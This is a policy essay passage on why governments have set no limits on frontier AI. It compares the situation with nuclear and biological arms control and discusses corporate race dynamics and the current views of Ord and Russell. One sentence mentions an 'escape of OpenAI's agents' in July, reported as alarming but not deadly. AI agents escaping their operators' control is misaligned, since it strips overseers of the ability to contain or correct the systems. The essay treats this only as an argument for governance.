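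Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his plan to the UN ten months after Hiroshima. It would have placed the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for lessons about later technologies, including that such radical schemes can attract broad support. Baruch started from an earlier American proposal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that proposal relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, and so depended on Moscow's consent.

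The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed before any controls began. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, another LessWrong post, describes the deal in Soviet eyes as accepting intrusive inspections now in return for a promise of American disarmament later. Chinese officials could raise a similar objection to a limit on AI that began while American developers were ahead.

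The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier for the superpowers to accept because it mainly restricted other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals and did not limit them until May 1972, almost 27 years after Hiroshima. Washington and Beijing could likewise probably agree more easily to keep frontier AI from third countries than to restrain themselves. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain that might work between rivals, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The United States is now doing roughly the opposite by withholding chips from China.

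Governments could ban biological weapons without inspections partly because generals saw little use for them. The lack of inspections mattered in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and other governments had no way to force an inspection. Attempts to add an inspection system collapsed in 2001. The military and economic incentives to cheat are much larger for AI, so an unverified promise would probably be worth less.

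#### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. In *The Precipice*, Ord asked the two countries to renew it, and in 2021 they extended it for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that when the treaty expired, the two countries had no agreed limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. They also mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked.

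Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, and the Kremlin expected them to take a long time (DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), written for a Russian state outlet, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement sets no limits on their arsenals.

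The negotiators finished the treaty in about a year because they had earlier treaties to copy and knew how to count missiles. The treaty's expiry suggests that even good inspections cannot preserve an agreement once the parties stop wanting it.

#### Which conditions AI shares

Two countries dominate AI, as two dominated nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and Gan points out that cooperation is easier when the players are few and the shared stake is large. Inspectors can also count chips, but they can't count ideas. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead.

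Other conditions for cooperation are also missing. Everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city before Baruch spoke, but BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that the harm from a new technology may not be so visible before governments try to control it. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July alarmed experts but killed no one. And in all four precedents, governments ran the weapons programmes, not private companies.

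Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three approaches to governing AI: non-proliferation, verified limits, and an international monopoly like the one Baruch proposed. They think a monopoly would require less intrusive monitoring but might require states to give up some sovereignty, and they conclude that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

### Why governments have set no limits

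Disbelief in the risk is probably the main explanation. A government that feared superintelligence and was held back only by distrust of its rival would have good reason to propose a deal with inspections, as the United States did for atomic energy in 1946. None appears to have done so for frontier AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which makes sense only if the winner is likely to keep control of what it has built. A minister who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand could honestly have signed the Bletchley warning. In the two-state example, that minister would race even if certain that the rival would not.

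The Cold War rivals signed treaties despite distrusting each other, so distrust today does not rule out cooperation. But it can start a race that neither side planned. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could prompt China to start racing.

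Verification has been neither necessary nor sufficient for past agreements. Governments banned biological weapons without it, and they let New START lapse even though the treaty provided for it. Gan raises a deeper problem, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself make a state less secure. An inspector who can tell what a data centre is training may also learn how to copy the model or where to sabotage the building. This problem would matter a great deal in serious negotiations, but it does not explain why none have begun.

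#### Companies and voters

Commercial competition would push developers to hurry even without China. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies progressing from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best scientists. They take 18 months when they compete, but would take 69 under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Gan attributes between 44 and 65 per cent of the extra catastrophe risk to the contest for customers, depending on how dangerous full speed is, and the rest to each company's neglect of the harm it may do to the others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies in a crowded enough market race even when they expect success to leave them worse off.

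Some AI executives have also supported slowing down. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis answered "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Critics suspected that government rules would mainly protect the largest companies from competitors. That is a fair worry about how to write a limit, but the executives' statements make it hard to blame the lack of a limit on corporate lobbying alone.

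The White House responded with a voluntary accord on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an accord does not slow the race, because each company gains as much from hurrying as before.

Voters do not seem to be demanding an AI race. In a February 2026 Pew survey cited in the LessWrong post on the prisoner's dilemma, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. But this worry may decide few votes, and leaders can more easily promise jobs and investment. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, finds the same preference for economic promises in G7 statements, which moved from early enthusiasm to safety and then back to prosperity. The AI summits also shifted from safety to prosperity, and Trump's election probably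 hastened the change.

### What Ord and Russell say now

In his February 2024 review, Ord judged that governance had improved and racing had worsened. He was struck that existential risk from AI had become a respectable subject for governments in just 16 months. But the race had spread from a few specialist laboratories to the largest companies on Earth, after Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google's search engine. Ord feared that these companies understood the dangers less well than the laboratories did, and would make it harder for the laboratories to "pull the emergency brake". He called the picture mixed and saw no clear reason to raise or lower his estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI.

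Ord still expected norms, treaties and institutions to take decades, which is realistic by the standards of nuclear arms control but probably too slow for AI. The pandemic had also weakened his expectation, in *The Precipice*, that a shock would make countries readier to share power. Looking back on Covid, he found that people united against a common threat for only a few months before dividing along familiar lines, and that the American and British governments spent disappointingly little on preventing the next pandemic.

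At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Russell told AFP that governments were letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, and called this "a total dereliction of duty". In 2019 he thought general regulation should wait until scientists knew how to make AI safe. Now he wants governments to act first, because he believes the companies cannot. He said the heads of the main AI companies each want to disarm, and that some have told him so privately, but that investors would dismiss any who did it alone.

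That is a trust dilemma among companies, and a government could end it in its own country by binding all of them at once. No such authority exists between countries, so Russell had come to Delhi to persuade governments one by one. The declaration the governments published four days later did not mention the risk.
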